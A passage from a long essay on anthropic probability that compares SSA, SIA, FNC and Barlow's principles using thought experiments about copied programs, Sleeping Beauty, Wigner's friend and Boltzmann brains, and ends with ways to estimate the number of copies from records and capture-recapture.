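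Stuart Armstrong objects in *Anthropics* that this makes FNC inconsistent over time. Before the flips, each copy has a credence of 50% that there are ten copies. It also knows that its credence will be 85.5% after three flips, whatever it sees, because all eight possible sequences have the same effect. Ordinarily, an agent's present credence should equal the average of the credences it expects to have later, so an agent that knows its credence will soon be 85.5% should already have that credence. If the copies see ten flips and then forget all but the last, their credence falls from 90.9% to 66.6%, although the forgotten flips had nothing to do with the operator's coin.

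The charge is arithmetically correct. It arises because "some copy saw HTT" and "some copy saw HHH" can both be true, so the eight possible pieces of evidence overlap and the usual averaging rule does not apply to them. One commenter replied to Armstrong that the credences before and after might answer slightly different questions. If so, it is unclear which credence the program should use.

In *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, Armstrong makes a similar objection to SIA. Suppose there is one copy of you and someone tosses a coin. If it lands tails, they duplicate you immediately, and if it lands heads, they duplicate you a minute later. Under SIA, the odds are 2:1 in favour of tails during that minute and even afterwards, a change you could have predicted. Some commenters answered that you lose information, because before the duplication you know you are not a duplicate and afterwards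 you don't. Armstrong replied that the duplicates remember everything the original knew.

SSA has a different problem, which is that deciding to create more copies can change the odds on a coin that has already landed. Suppose there is one copy on heads and ten on tails, and you know that you are the latest copy made so far. SSA favours heads by 10:1. You also have a lever that will create nine more copies if the coin landed heads and do nothing if it landed tails. Once you decide to pull it, you are one of ten either way, so the odds become 1:1. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't happen if the reference class leaves out the later copies, but that again raises the question of who chooses the class.

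These problems for SIA and FNC arise only when the number of copies or their memories change. In the one-or-ten case both stay fixed, so no rule produces a predictable shift once the program is running.

### Barlow's four principles

Barlow approaches the matter from the other direction. He lists properties that a copy's probabilities ought to have and works out which can hold together. In his model there is a set of numbered cells, some of them occupied by identical observers, and a *classical observer* outside, whose existence doesn't depend on how the experiment turns out. In the one-or-ten case, the cells are the machines and the classical observer is the operator, before she looks at the coin. The four principles are:

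1. *Null sets.* A copy gives probability zero to anything that the operator does, and is certain that its own machine is running.
2. *Indifference.* If a copy learns exactly which machines are running, it gives each of them the same probability of being its own.
3. *Equivalent information.* A copy that learns it is on machine 1 gives the coin the same probabilities as the operator does when she learns that machine 1 is running.
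4. *Principal Principle.* A copy that knows nothing about its location gives the coin the same probabilities as the operator does, given that at least one machine is running.

Barlow explains the third principle with a telephone call. The operator decides in advance to ring machine 1, and a copy answers. She now knows that machine 1 is running, and the copy knows that it is on machine 1. They can tell each other everything they know, and neither learns anything new from the other, so they should agree about the coin.

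All four principles sound reasonable, but the first three are enough to settle the answer. Machine 1 runs however the coin lands, so the operator's call gives her no evidence about the coin, and she still assigns each outcome a probability of one half. By the third principle, a copy on machine 1 must do the same, so "one copy, and I am on machine 1" and "ten copies, and I am on machine 1" have the same probability, *p*. By the second principle, each of the other nine locations in the ten-copy world also has probability *p*. There are eleven possibilities, so *p* = 1/11, and the probability of ten copies is 10/11.

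Barlow's theorem extends this to any number of cells and any chances of occupation, provided that every cell is connected to every other by a chain in which each cell and the next might both be occupied. Exactly one probability measure then satisfies the first three principles. Its probability for each outcome is the operator's probability times the number of observers in that outcome, divided by the average number of observers. In the one-or-ten case the average is 5.5, so the probability of ten observers is 1/2 × 10 ÷ 5.5, which is again 10/11. SIA gives the same answer, but the theorem does not assume that you were drawn at random from a class.

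The fourth principle does not allow any such reweighting. Barlow proves as a corollary that all four principles can hold together only if the number of observers is fixed whenever there are any. Anyone who is uncertain how many copies exist must therefore give up one of the principles.

Someone who keeps the Principal Principle and drops equivalent information gets what Barlow calls the Halfer measure, which gives probability 1/2 to the lone copy and 1/20 to each of the ten locations in the other world. If a copy with these credences learns that it is on machine 1, its odds become 1/2 to 1/20, so it is 10/11 confident that it is alone, while the operator on the other end of the telephone stays at 1/2. The result is stranger if the operator runs the copies one per day, with no memories carried over, and tosses the coin only at the end of the first day. A copy that learns it is the first day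 must then give probability 10/11 to heads on a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. For sequential experiments like this one, Barlow shows that the third principle is equivalent to requiring the copies and the operator to agree about future events.

### The answers to Sleeping Beauty

The same choice divides *thirders* from *halfers* on Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Thirders give heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes, and 1/2 if she then learns that it is Monday, the day of the first waking. Halfers start at 1/2 and move to 2/3. David Lewis accepted the 2/3, though according to Barlow nearly everyone since has found it unsatisfactory. *Double halfers* want 1/2 both times. Barlow shows that ordinary conditional probability then makes Beauty certain, on waking, that it is Monday, so most double halfers use a different rule for conditioning.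 SSA gives the halfer answers if the reference class contains only Beauty's own wakings, and SIA gives the thirder answers. Neal holds that FNC also gives 1/3, which requires the two wakings to differ in some detail that Beauty notices.

Barlow considers an example by the philosopher John Pittard a severe challenge to halfers. An experimenter picks one of four people at random to be the "Waker". Three times during the night, he wakes the Waker and one of the others, a different one each time, lets them talk, and then makes them both forget it. Anna wakes and sees Beth. One of them must be the Waker, and nothing distinguishes them, so the obvious answer is that each has a probability of 1/2, which is what the thirder measure gives. Under the halfer measure, Anna keeps her original probability of 1/4 that she is the Waker and so gives Beth 3/4, while Beth gives herself 1/4 and Anna 3/4. They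 won't find a fact that only one of them knows, however long they talk. Pittard accepts this result and remains a halfer.

Opinion is still divided. Barlow cites a review by Peter Winkler which suggests that most philosophers are thirders, although the published papers don't reflect this. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, also calls the thirder position dominant, but argues against it. He disputes, among other things, Elga's argument that the experimenters might as well toss the coin on Monday evening, in which case Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. Zhang replies that Beauty would then know the toss is still to come, which she doesn't know in the original problem. He calculates that if the coin has already been tossed, learning that it is Monday should move her probability for heads to 2/3.

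That calculation starts from probabilities of 1/2 for heads and Monday and 1/4 for tails and Monday, which only a halfer would accept, so it shows that the halfer view is consistent but doesn't refute Elga. The telephone argument also works if the coin has already been tossed, since an outsider who reaches Beauty on Monday still learns nothing about the result. Zhang compares thirders to the mathematician d'Alembert, who thought that the chance of getting at least one head in two tosses was 2/3 because he counted "heads at once", "tails then heads" and "tails then tails" as equally likely. This criticism would be fair if Elga had simply counted three possible wakings, but Elga argues separately that they are equally likely.

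*The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropics* rejects the whole debate, arguing that reasoning as if you were a sample of observers is incoherent as probability theory and has no proper connection with the selection effects that statisticians study.

### A shift that nothing corrects

If SIA is right, premise 3 is wrong. The program then favours ten copies by 10:1 before the lamp has flashed, and the flashes don't change those odds, just as they wouldn't have changed even odds.

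The odds are also 10:1 whichever way the coin landed. The balls you drew from the urn depended on what was in it, so they moved the odds towards the truth, but SIA shifts the odds by the same amount whatever the truth is. If the coin landed heads, the only copy is 10/11 confident that nine others are running, and no observation will ever make it less confident. The posterior for the true number stays at 1/11 if there is one copy and at 10/11 if there are ten. SIA therefore has the same effect on the program's credences as a different prior would, and the number of copies is no more learnable with SIA than without it.

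Defenders of SIA can reasonably reply that most copies are right. If the operator repeats the experiment 200 times and gets 100 heads, she will start 100 lone copies and 1,000 copies in groups of ten. Of these 1,100 copies, 10/11 belong to groups of ten, so a credence of 10/11 matches the frequency. The lone copies are badly wrong, but a rule that made them more confident of being alone would also make ten times as many copies more confident of being alone when they are not.

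Zhang thinks this is the wrong thing to count. If you win one pound on heads and two on tails, a third of your winnings will come from heads, but the probability of heads is still one half. He argues that, in the same way, the share of experiments matters, not the share of wakings. A program that is always confident of ten copies favours the wrong answer in half of the experiments. In a similar exchange in the comments on *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, one person said that SIA is for people who want most of their copies to be right, and SSA for people who want to be right in most branches of the world. Another answered that the number of copies is an objective fact, while the division of the world into branches or apartments can be arbitrary.

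Part of the dispute disappears if the repetitions really take place. Suppose a second building runs the same experiment with its own coin, and the reference class includes the copies in both. Both coins land heads with probability 1/4, they differ with probability 1/2, and both land tails with probability 1/4. The share of copies that belong to a group of ten is 0, 10/11 and 1 respectively. SSA averages these shares, weighted by their probabilities, which gives a copy a 70% credence that it is one of ten. With one building the figure was 50%, and with thousands it is very nearly 10/11. With that many buildings, the total number of copies is almost certain to be within a small percentage of its average, which is the condition under which Barlow's two measures agree. He proves a similar result for a model of the cosmological constant, where observers in a large enough multiverse reach the same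 estimates with either measure.

So SSA gives the same answer as SIA when there are many experiments, but it also implies that a sealed-off building on the other side of the world can change what a program believes about its own coin. Betting does not obviously settle which answer is right for a single experiment, because the bets a copy should accept depend on how it values the other copies' winnings.

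None of this helps a lone copy find out that it is alone. SIA may well be the right rule for choosing what probability to assign, but probabilities can be well calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. If it rains on ten days out of eleven, a forecaster who announces a 10/11 chance of rain every morning will be perfectly calibrated, even though the forecast is the same on dry days as on rainy ones.

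### The Presumptuous Philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the Presumptuous Philosopher. In Neal's version, two theories of the universe are equally plausible on ordinary evidence. One implies that there are about ten trillion intelligent species, and the other implies that there are about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that the first theory is a trillion times more likely. If physicists then find experimental evidence against that theory, he keeps his opinion on the grounds that the chance of error or fraud is far greater than one in a trillion.

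A program that uses SIA can be presumptuous too. Suppose the operator starts one copy on heads and a billion on tails, and every copy can read a meter that shows how many were started, with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Under SIA, the program starts with odds of a billion to one in favour of a billion copies. If the meter shows one copy, the reading divides those odds by about a million, so the program still favours a billion copies by about 1,000 to 1. If the coin landed heads, the program is confidently wrong despite a correct reading from an almost perfect meter. But its odds again match the frequencies over many repetitions. A wrong reading after tails is rare, but it misleads a billion copies at once, so about a thousand copies see a false "one" for every copy that sees a true one.

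Bostrom takes the story of the presumptuous philosopher as a reason to reject SIA. Barlow thinks the difficulties of the halfer position are more immediate and more fundamental. That argument compares the difficulties of the two positions but doesn't justify the philosopher's confidence.

Neal replies by separating two versions of the story. In one, the universe is the same size under both theories, but observers occupy it more densely under one than the other. He thinks SIA and FNC are right about this version, and Barlow's model of life on many planets helps explain why. Suppose that life arises on 90% of planets according to one theory and on 10% according to the other. An outsider who inspects one planet chosen in advance and finds life there should favour the first theory by 9:1. An inhabitant who uses SIA gets the same 9:1 from learning that life arose on her own planet. An inhabitant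 of a large universe who uses the halfer measure gets almost no evidence from it, because under either theory life was almost certain to arise on some planet.

In the other version, the theories disagree about the size of the universe. Neal argues that this version supports no clear conclusion, partly because thought experiments become unreliable when their assumptions are extreme enough. The one-or-ten case looks more like a dispute about density, because the ten machines exist however the coin lands and the hypotheses differ over how many are running. But the operator already knows that machine 1 is on, so her inspection would be informative only if she rang one of machines 2 to 10.

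If the number of copies has no upper limit, SIA may give no answer. With the earlier prior of 1/2 for one copy, 1/4 for two, 1/8 for three and so on, the average number is two, and SIA changes the first three probabilities to 1/4, 1/4 and 3/16. But if the prior probability of *n* copies is 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)), which also adds up to 1, the average is infinite. The weights that SIA assigns then have an infinite total, so no set of probabilities is proportional to them. Barlow notes that plausible extensions of the thirder's method lead to certainty that the universe is infinite, before anyone has looked at it. Cosmologists who work with infinite universes usually avoid the problem by counting observers per unit of volume.

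## What copies with different memories can learn from frequencies

Premise 2 holds in the one-or-ten case because every copy sees the same lamp. It fails if the operator keeps making copies and puts them in rooms of different colours. Each copy then remembers its own series of colours, and the proportion of each colour in a typical series depends on how many copies she sent to rooms of that colour.

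### Twenty rounds of red and blue rooms

Suppose the operator starts one program and tosses a fair coin to choose a number *m*, which is 1 on heads and 9 on tails. In each round she pauses every running copy and replaces it with *m* + 1 copies, one in a red simulated room and *m* in blue ones. Every copy remembers the earlier rounds and knows the procedure, but doesn't know how the coin landed. What should a copy believe about *m* after twenty rounds?

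The figures below are calculated from the definitions of SSA and SIA, not measured in experiments. The reference class for SSA is the copies running at the end of the twentieth round.

If *m* is 1, the number of copies doubles each round and ends at 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. There are also 1,048,576 possible sequences of twenty colours, and one copy remembers each of them. If *m* is 9, there are 10²⁰ copies at the end. Of these, 9*ᵏ* remember any given sequence with *k* blue rooms, because in each round there are nine ways to be in a blue room and one way to be in a red one.

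If *m* is 9, about 0.15% of all copies remember eighteen blue rooms and two red ones in a particular order, and if *m* is 1, one copy in 1,048,576 does. For a copy with that memory, SSA favours *m* = 9 by the ratio of these shares, about 1,570 to 1. For a copy that remembers ten blue rooms and ten red ones, the shares are one in 29 billion if *m* is 9 and one in 1,048,576 if *m* is 1, so SSA favours *m* = 1 by about 27,000 to 1.

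SIA compares hypotheses by the number of copies that have the memory, not the share. The sequence with ten blue rooms is remembered by 9¹⁰ copies if *m* is 9 and by one copy if *m* is 1. SIA therefore favours *m* = 9 by about 3.5 billion to 1, whereas SSA reaches the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

| Blue rooms remembered, out of 20 | SSA favours | SIA favours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | *m* = 9 by 127,000 to 1 | *m* = 9 by 12 quintillion to 1 |
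| 18 | *m* = 9 by 1,570 to 1 | *m* = 9 by 150 quadrillion to 1 |
| 15 | *m* = 9 by 2.2 to 1 | *m* = 9 by 206 trillion to 1 |
| 10 | *m* = 1 by 27,000 to 1 | *m* = 9 by 3.5 billion to 1 |
| 0 | *m* = 1 by 95 trillion to 1 | neither |

With SSA, most copies learn the value of *m*. If *m* is 1, about 2% of the copies remember fifteen or more blue rooms after twenty rounds and wrongly favour 9. If *m* is 9, about 1% remember fewer than fifteen and wrongly favour 1. Both shares shrink towards zero as the rounds continue but never reach it, because every sequence of colours belongs to some copy. Some copies are therefore certain to be misled, so this is learning in a weaker sense than with the urn, where the one person drawing balls would almost certainly find the answer.

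The answer also depends on the reference class. If it includes eight billion human beings as well as the copies, SSA favors *m* = 1 by less than 4:1 after ten blue rooms and ten red ones, down from 27,000:1. The humans far outnumber the million copies that exist if *m* is 1, but they add almost nothing to a population of 10²⁰.

### Why the two rules disagree

Under SSA, each blue room multiplies the odds in favour of *m* = 9 by 1.8, since 90% of copies go to blue rooms if *m* is 9 and 50% do if *m* is 1. Each red room divides the odds by 5. Under SIA, a blue room multiplies the odds by 9 and a red room leaves them unchanged. SIA's multiplier is five times SSA's in both cases, because each copy turns into ten copies if *m* is 9 and only two if *m* is 1. After twenty rounds, SIA's total multiplier is 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) times SSA's, whatever colours a copy has seen.

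Under SIA, no room colour counts as evidence against *m* = 9. If *m* is 1, only one copy out of 1,048,576, the one that remembers only red rooms, stays at even odds. All the others favour *m* = 9, more than half of them by billions to one, and further rounds make the error worse. So *m* is not learnable with SIA, even though the copies' memories differ and the proportion of blue rooms is a good guide to the value of *m*.

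A defender of SIA can answer, as in the one-or-ten case, that the odds match the frequencies over many repetitions of the experiment. When *m* is 9, SSA misleads only 1% of the 10²⁰ copies, but that 1% is about a trillion times the entire population when *m* is 1. SIA avoids misleading this minority but misleads nearly everyone when *m* is 1.

FNC gives a third answer. If the colours are all that distinguishes the copies, it leaves the odds at 1:1, because under both hypotheses some copy is certain to remember any given sequence.

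*Probability in the Everett World* raises a similar difficulty for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe. If your evidence includes the outcomes you believe happened in other branches as well as the one you saw, it is the same however the branches are weighted. You could reply that you are entitled to regard yourself as typical, so what you saw is probably similar to what most others saw. SSA makes that assumption explicit, and without something like it the colours would not help a copy.

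### Proportions and totals

SSA and SIA agree if the total number of rooms is fixed. Suppose the operator always uses ten rooms per copy, and the coin decides whether one is red and nine are blue or there are five of each. Under both rules, a copy that remembers eighteen blue rooms favours the first arrangement by 1,570 to 1, and a copy that remembers ten blue rooms favours the second by 27,000 to 1. Both arrangements produce 10²⁰ copies, so comparing numbers of copies gives the same result as comparing shares.

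If two hypotheses agree on the proportion of copies that see each colour and differ only on the total number of copies, an agent using SSA learns nothing about which is true. Suppose one hypothesis is that each copy turns into one red-room copy and nine blue-room copies every round, and the other is that it turns into two and eighteen. On both hypotheses, 90% of the new copies see blue in every round, so any given sequence of colours belongs to the same share of the final population. The agent's odds therefore stay the same, although after twenty rounds the second population is about a million times as large as the first. An agent using SIA doubles its odds in favour of the second hypothesis each round, whatever colour it sees.

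In the original example, SSA could identify *m* only because the copies already knew that there was exactly one red room for each of them, so the proportion of red rooms determined the total number of rooms. If the operator might have used any number of red rooms, a copy that had seen blue nine times out of ten could infer that there were roughly nine blue rooms for every red one, but not whether each round made ten copies or ten thousand.

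The frequencies also depend on which copies survive. Suppose the operator makes nine copies in red rooms and nine in blue ones, then shuts down eight of the red-room copies before the next round. Among the surviving copies, the proportions of remembered colours are the same as if she had made only one red-room copy.

### Telling copying apart from chance

Even the proportion may come from something other than copying. Imagine a large number of copies, each with its own random device. In each round the device picks a colour, and the operator then replaces that copy with some number of copies in rooms of that colour. The following three arrangements produce the same frequencies:

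| Chance of blue | Copies made on blue | Copies made on red | Chance × copies, blue to red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 9 | 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 9/10 | 1 | 1 | 9 to 1 |

The first arrangement has equal chances and unequal copying, while the third has unequal chances and a number of copies that never grows. If there are enough copies at the start for the shares to be close to their averages, about 90% of copies remember blue for any given round, and the share that remembers any particular sequence of colours is the same in all three arrangements. A copy that uses SSA can therefore learn the product of a colour's chance and its number of copies, but not how much of it comes from each. SIA raises the odds of the first arrangement over the third by a factor of 5 per round, again whatever the copies see.

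In *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, Jones and Müller (2024) derive the general formula from a thought experiment. Two people, Freya and Wigner, go to sleep, and experimenters multiply each into *N* copies, with one pair in each laboratory. They then toss a fair coin in each laboratory and, if it lands heads, duplicate that laboratory's Freya but not its Wigner. Everyone wakes up, unable to tell whether the Freya in their laboratory was duplicated, and says how likely it is that their laboratory's coin landed tails.

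With a thousand laboratories, about 500 coins land heads and 500 tails. The laboratories with heads then contain about 1,000 copies of Freya and 500 of Wigner, while those with tails contain about 500 of each. Under Elga's principle, every copy gives equal credence to being any of the copies of the same person, so Freya's credence in tails is 1/3 and Wigner's is 1/2. Jones and Müller illustrate the difference with a ticket that costs 66 cents and pays a dollar on heads. If every copy buys one, the Freyas together gain about $10 and the Wigners together lose about $160.

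The same reasoning works for any random process. If outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ* and leads to *mᵢ* copies, then about *N* × *pᵢ* × *mᵢ* copies will see it, so Freya's credence in it should be proportional to *mᵢ* × *pᵢ*.

Jones and Müller want the formula to hold for a single laboratory too. Elga's principle alone does not establish this, because it applies only when the number of copies is fixed. They therefore add an assumption, "no update on irrelevant information". If all the copies are about to go through the same procedure independently, learning which copy you are should not change what you expect to see. So a Freya who learns before the toss that she is in laboratory 7 should keep her credence of 1/3. They argue that, from her point of view, the rest of the experiment involves only one laboratory, so a Freya who really is in the only laboratory should have the same credence.

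A supporter of SSA can reject this last step, because under SSA other laboratories matter, just as a second building did in the one-or-ten case. Applying SSA to the copies of Freya gives her a credence in heads of 50% with one laboratory, about 58% with two, and close to 67% with thousands. Jones and Müller assume, without proving it, that the other laboratories are irrelevant.

Suppose there is one laboratory and the experimenters make a total of *M* copies of Freya if the coin lands heads. Her credence in tails is 1/(*M* + 1), which is tiny if *M* is large, while Wigner's is still 1/2, even though they are in the same room with the same coin and know the same facts. Jones and Müller prove that Elga's principle and the assumption about irrelevant information are together incompatible with the rule that one agent should adopt another's confident prediction if both have the same knowledge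 and use the same theory. They suggest that the disagreement looks less paradoxical if the question is "Will I find myself in a world where the coin shows heads?", since "I" refers to a different person when Freya asks it than when Wigner does.

### Whether experience can choose the rule

SSA and SIA lead to opposite conclusions from the same twenty memories, and further experience might not show which to trust. Another of Jones and Müller's thought experiments suggests why. Freya goes to sleep and experimenters duplicate her. One copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. Both then go back to sleep, and the experimenters erase their memories of the rooms and merge them into one Freya. Beforehand, she might reasonably wonder which colour she will see. Classical physics can describe everything that happens to the two bodies, but it gives her no probability for blue, and any probability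 she picks is compatible with everything outside observers could measure.

Freya could try to find the probability of seeing blue by repeating the duplication many times without the erasure and counting how often she sees it. Jones and Müller reply that there would then be many Freyas, each with her own statistics, and that someone would still have to decide whose statistics count. With one red and one blue room per round, the twenty-round experiment produces a copy that has seen only blue, another that has seen only red, and copies with every frequency in between. Averaging over all of them gives one half only because it gives every copy equal weight, which is the assumption the experiment was meant to test.

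*One world versus many* (2009) illustrates the problem with people in a branching universe who repeatedly press a red button and see one of two results each time. They believe that the results have unknown weights, and they use a standard learning method to estimate them from the frequencies they see. There are no weights, but the people in every branch become nearly certain that the weights match their own frequencies. They know that people in other branches have seen other frequencies, and they conclude that only their own branch and those like it matter for testing theories.

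*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the most direct argument that experience can favour one rule over another. UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent settles on the best overall policy for all its copies instead of revising its beliefs as it goes along. The game in the post works as follows, with the number *N* set to 10:

1. An event happens with odds of 1 to 10. If it happens, you turn into 100 copies. Otherwise you remain one person.
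2. You choose in advance whether each copy gets a dollar if the event happens, or gets one if it does not.
3. Everyone who exists at the end of the round remembers it and plays again.

SIA multiplies the odds of the event by 100, giving 10 to 1 in favour of your having been copied, while SSA, applied to a single round, gives 10 to 1 against. Suppose you start out confident in SSA but find, round after round, that you have been copied. The post compares this to seeing a coin repeatedly land heads, and suggests that you would eventually be tempted to change your mind.

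To make sense of the temptation, the post describes an ordinary game with no copying. Someone tosses a hidden coin to choose between an "SSA world" and an "SIA world". A computer then simulates the rounds and uses the chosen rule to pick which copy the player becomes. The player can use Bayes' rule to learn how the coin landed, since each round shifts the odds by a factor of 10 one way or the other. A player who has been copied five times and not copied three times has odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the SIA world and should bet on being copied again.

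The post supposes that in the real game, which has no hidden coin, a UDT agent values each copy's welfare by the average of the weights SSA and SIA would give it. A copy that remembers five copyings and three rounds without one has 100 times as much weight under SIA as under SSA, so its next choice mostly affects descendants whose weight comes from SIA. Betting on being copied wins for about 90% of the weight, and betting against it wins for about 10%. The copy therefore bets as if it had learned that SIA is true, while a copy with the opposite memories bets as if it had learned that SSA is true. The agent's values stay at fifty-fifty throughout, and only the part of the future that each copy can affect changes.

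One commenter asked whether someone could do the experiment and find out which rule is true, "for myself but nobody else". The author answered that a mind running on a computer could do this, but that different ways of counting would give different winners. Suppose 1,100 people each play one round. The event happens to about 100 of them, who become 10,000 copies, and the other 1,000 stay as they are. Ten elevenths of the people who exist afterwards remember being copied and so have evidence for SIA. But ten elevenths of the original players have a descendant with evidence for SSA. To judge which group has learned the truth, we first have to decide whether to count copies or original players.

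Another commenter objected that a suitable choice of values can produce any pattern of updating, including patterns that break the rules of probability. In his example, an agent goes through ten coin tosses, each of which creates copies of it only on tails. Suppose the agent values money that its copies receive just after heads, tails, heads, but places little or no value on money they receive after one more toss, whichever way it lands. If these values were probabilities, the value for the three-toss sequence would equal the sum of the values for the two four-toss sequences that extend it. It doesn't, so the agent seems to update in a way that no Bayesian could.

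This objection seems right. The post shows that an agent which begins with a mixture of SSA and SIA in its values will behave like a Bayesian choosing between them. But this behaviour comes from the initial mixture, and nothing in the game favours that mixture over others. In reply to another comment, the author points out that an agent could give a third of the weight to a rule based on physical continuity and would then appear to learn that rule, too, in some of its histories. He presents this as an advantage, since the method doesn't depend on any particular view, but it also means that the game can't be used to decide between the views.

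### Testing the rule together with a theory

Physicists have instead tried treating assumptions about who we are as part of a scientific theory. Page (2008) argues in *Insufficiency of the Quantum State for Deducing Observational Probabilities* that a complete description of a universe with many copies of an observer doesn't determine what one of them should expect to see. He gives four rules for getting these probabilities from the same quantum state. One weights each possible size of universe by the number of places in it where an observation could occur, much as SIA does, and another averages over those places, as SSA does. A third treats all observations that occur anywhere as equally probable. In the red and blue rooms, this third rule gives each of the 1,048,576 sequences the same probability whether *m* is 1 or 9, so nobody would learn anything about *m* from them.

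In *Science in a Very Large Universe*, Srednicki and Hartle (2009) propose testing such assumptions along with the theory. Suppose a theory *T* implies that *N* copies of all our data exist. A *xerographic distribution*, ξ, gives, for each copy, the probability that we are that copy. Srednicki and Hartle call the pair (*T*, ξ) a *framework* and apply Bayes' rule to it as a single hypothesis.

A uniform ξ expresses the assumption that we are typical, but Srednicki and Hartle also allow a non-uniform ξ. They think no part of a framework should start with a probability of 1, because any scientific assumption might be wrong.

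Their method can be applied to the rooms by comparing three frameworks. In the first two, a copy is equally likely to be any of the copies. In the third, *m* is 9, but in each round a copy is as likely to be in the red room as in the nine blue rooms combined. The last two columns give the relative likelihoods of two sequences of memories, with the lowest in each column set to 1.

| Framework | Expected share of blue | 18 blue, 2 red | 10 blue, 10 red |
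|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 1, uniform | 50% | 1 | 27,000 |
| *m* = 9, uniform | 90% | 1,570 | 1 |
| *m* = 9, half the weight on red | 50% | 1 | 27,000 |

If the three frameworks start with equal probabilities, a copy that remembers eighteen blue rooms becomes about 99.9% confident in the second. So evidence can count for or against an assumption about typicality, as Srednicki and Hartle claim. But a copy that remembers ten of each assigns equal credence to the first and third frameworks, and so a credence of about one half to *m* = 9. These two frameworks are observationally equivalent, so their relative probability depends only on the prior, however many rounds there are.

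In cosmology, too, a successful prediction supports the combination of a framework and an assumption about typicality without showing that each is right. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) points out that different assumptions about typicality can lead to the same prediction when they belong to different frameworks. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) extends Srednicki and Hartle's model to compare a wider range of assumptions by their likelihoods.

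Past data can also favour an assumption for a bad reason. Srednicki and Hartle compare assuming that we are typical of all observers with assuming that we are typical of those who have exactly our data. The second assumption fits the data better, but only because every observer with our data saw what we saw. In the rooms, a copy that assumes it is typical only of copies with its own sequence of colours gives that sequence a probability of 1, compared with less than one in a million under the first framework. It learns nothing about *m*, because the probability is 1 whatever *m* is. Srednicki and Hartle therefore give more weight to whether a framework makes firm predictions about new data and whether those predictions succeed.

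Srednicki and Hartle's main example in *The Xerographic Distribution* (2010) concerns *Boltzmann brains*, observers that form by random fluctuation and remember a past that never happened. They imagine a theory that predicts one ordinary observer with our data and a great many Boltzmann brains with the same data. If we are equally likely to be any of them (a uniform ξ), we should expect our surroundings to become very unlike our past. We wait a few seconds and nothing strange happens, so the theory combined with a uniform ξ is almost certainly wrong. If ξ instead puts all its weight on the ordinary observer, the same theory passes the test.

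Some cosmologists would keep the uniform distribution and reject the theory. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) argues that we assume we are typical whenever we interpret an experiment. According to this paper, Hartle and Srednicki's 2007 formula, which uses only the fact that someone saw a result, would end experimental science, because with enough laboratories in the universe even a very improbable result is almost certain to occur in one of them.

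This is a good argument against having no ξ at all, and Srednicki and Hartle accept in their later papers that every laboratory experiment involves some assumption of typicality, but they deny that the assumption must always be uniform. For ordinary experiments, they see no physical difference that could justify favouring some laboratories over others, whereas Boltzmann brains differ from ordinary observers in having unreliable memories.

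The test of waiting a few seconds has its own weakness, because the memory of those uneventful seconds could be false. Jones and Müller note that in a universe dominated by Boltzmann brains, most observers who seem to remember making a series of confirming observations are Boltzmann brains too. Srednicki and Hartle acknowledge their working assumption that our records are faithful, and argue that all of science relies on it. The copies in the red and blue rooms have more reason to trust their memories, because they know the operator preserves them.

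Jones and Müller also mention a rule from Müller's earlier work that does not count copies. It gives more probability to futures that a short computer program could generate from an observer's past, so it favours those that continue established patterns. Under this rule you should expect the next few minutes to be ordinary even if nearly all your copies are Boltzmann brains, so an uneventful wait would not be evidence against a universe full of them.

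## Learning the count from records and theories

Premise 1, that the hypotheses differ only in the number of copies, does not hold for most real hypotheses about copies. An operator who starts ten programs instead of one fills more disk space and probably writes down what she did. A physical theory that implies many copies of you also has consequences you can check in the sky or the laboratory.

### Counters and logs

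Suppose the operator puts a counter on the wall of the simulated room. It shows how many machines are running, but there is a 1% chance that she wired it wrongly, so that it shows ten for one and one for ten. The program would see a ten with probability 0.99 if there are ten copies and 0.01 if there is one, so seeing a ten moves the odds from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of ten copies. Every copy sees the same counter, so they are still exact duplicates.

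Checking the counter again doesn't help, because a wrongly wired counter would be wrong every time. Adding detail to a log doesn't help much either. If there is a one-in-twenty chance that the operator would write a convincing log of ten launches whichever way the coin fell, the log can't raise the odds of ten launches above 20:1, however long it is. A launch log might also omit later shutdowns, in which case it shows how many copies started but not how many are still running.

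A second record helps if its errors have a different cause. If the counter and a separate log each have a 1% chance of being wrong, independently, and both show ten, the odds are 9,801:1 in favor of ten. If the log copies its figure from the counter, the odds are still 99:1. Even a 10% chance that the log copies the counter lowers the odds from 9,801:1 to about 900:1.

The program could try to estimate how reliable the records are by comparing them across many buildings. A similar method estimates the accuracy of two imperfect medical tests by comparing their results in two groups of patients, but Gustafson (2009), in *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models*, points out that it assumes the tests' errors are independent. Two tests with similar chemistry may well make the same mistakes. Without the assumption, two groups give eight unknowns and at most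 six quantities from which to calculate them. Three groups give nine of each, but a proof from 2005 shows that the unknowns still aren't identified.

The program can learn more by experimenting. If it starts another copy and sees the counter go up by one, it learns that the counter responds to copying. But it would not discover that the counter had never included the machines in the basement.

### Marking and meeting

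An agent that can meet other copies can estimate their number in the way that biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the operator connects a large number of copies to a shared simulated hall and picks one to do the counting. It meets 20 others at random and gives each a badge. The next day it meets 30 at random, and 6 of them have badges. Since a fifth of the second sample has badges, probably about a fifth of all the others do:

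estimated number = 20 marked × 30 sampled ÷ 6 marked in the sample = 100

This is the *capture-recapture* method. According to *Population Estimation Methods for Free-Ranging Dogs*, Laplace used it in 1786 to estimate the population of France. In *Reducing effects of dispersal on the bias of 2-sample mark-recapture estimators*, McNair, Ruetz and colleagues (2018) trace its use by fisheries scientists back to at least 1904. They use a version that corrects for small samples by adding one to each of the three numbers and subtracting one from the result, which gives 92 instead of 100. They also report that the method needs at least seven marked animals in the second sample to be accurate, so six is slightly too few.

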